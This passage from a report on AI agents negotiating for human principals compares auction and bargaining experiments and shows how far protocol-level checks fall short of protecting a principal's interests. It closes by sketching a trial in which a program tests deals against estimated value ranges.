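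The auctions in the same study had a stricter rule. Buyers could not bid more than the item was worth to them, and sellers could not ask for less than their cost. A trade took place only if the bid was at least as high as the ask, at a price halfway between the two, so neither side could end up worse off. Even so, the auctions with Claude Opus 5.5 lost more than a third of the available gain when agents knew one another's exact values. For the exchange of goods, the study describes checks that the agents own what they offer and that the offer is still open, but no check that a trade benefits both sides.

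Other checks cover only the rules of the negotiation. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, placed a program between two agents to stop messages that break the protocol, such as an offer made out of turn. They tested two small Llama models in 30 negotiations per condition. The agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. The values assigned to one agent made the first good worth twice as much as the second, and the other agent had the opposite preference. The best division, in which each agent takes all of the good it prefers, has a total value of 400, compared with 300 for an equal split.

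With a structured protocol but no checking program, the average total was 76% of the best possible value for one model and 84% for the other. With the program, the figures were 78% and 83%. The results with the program varied less from one negotiation to the next but were hardly better on average.

Albayaydh and Zhao also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. An agent's best strategy in such an auction is to bid its true value, whatever the others do. The item was worth 90 to the winning agent. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

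A bid of 100 follows the protocol, and it did no harm here because the rivals valued the item much less. But if a rival had bid 95, the agent would have paid 95 for something worth 90 to its principal. A program given only the protocol can't detect this risk.

### Checks that know only part of the principal's preferences

None of these six experiments combines a formal safety check with real preferences that the agent knows only in part.

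| Study | What the agent had to go on | Check on deals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A short interview with a real person | No approval by the principal |
| Liang and Xu | An exact formula for profit | None from outside |
| Zhang and colleagues | An exact limit price | The evaluator counts breaches |
| Cosentino and colleagues | An assigned utility function | A deal must beat the worst permitted contract |
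| Albayaydh and Zhao | Assigned values | Protocol rules |
| Erdogan and colleagues | Exact costs and values | Blocks losing deals in price bargaining |

Erdogan and colleagues themselves list uncertain preferences and changing goals among the real-world conditions that their experiments leave out.

Suppose the safeguard that blocked the $55 deal had been given only a range of $35 to $50 for the item's value to the buyer. It would still have blocked that deal, because $55 is above the whole range. But to guarantee that the buyer ended no worse off, it would also have had to block every price above $35. The seller's cost was $35, so no deal that benefited the seller could have passed. If the safeguard had instead allowed every price that might be safe, the buyer could have paid $50 and lost $8.60.

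A trial could build on Project Deal. After the interview, the agent would estimate a range for what each item is worth to its principal, and a program would test every deal over the whole range. The researchers would separately ask participants for their true limits and hide the answers from the agents. They could then count how often the range contained the true limit and how many good deals the program blocked.

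The trial would also have to detect losses caused by facts that nobody mentioned, such as a participant already owning the same snowboard. Asking participants to rate their deals may not be enough, given how similar their ratings were in Project Deal. It would be better to let each participant cancel any deal free of charge before the goods changed hands. Cancelling a deal that had passed the test would show that the participant preferred the baseline.
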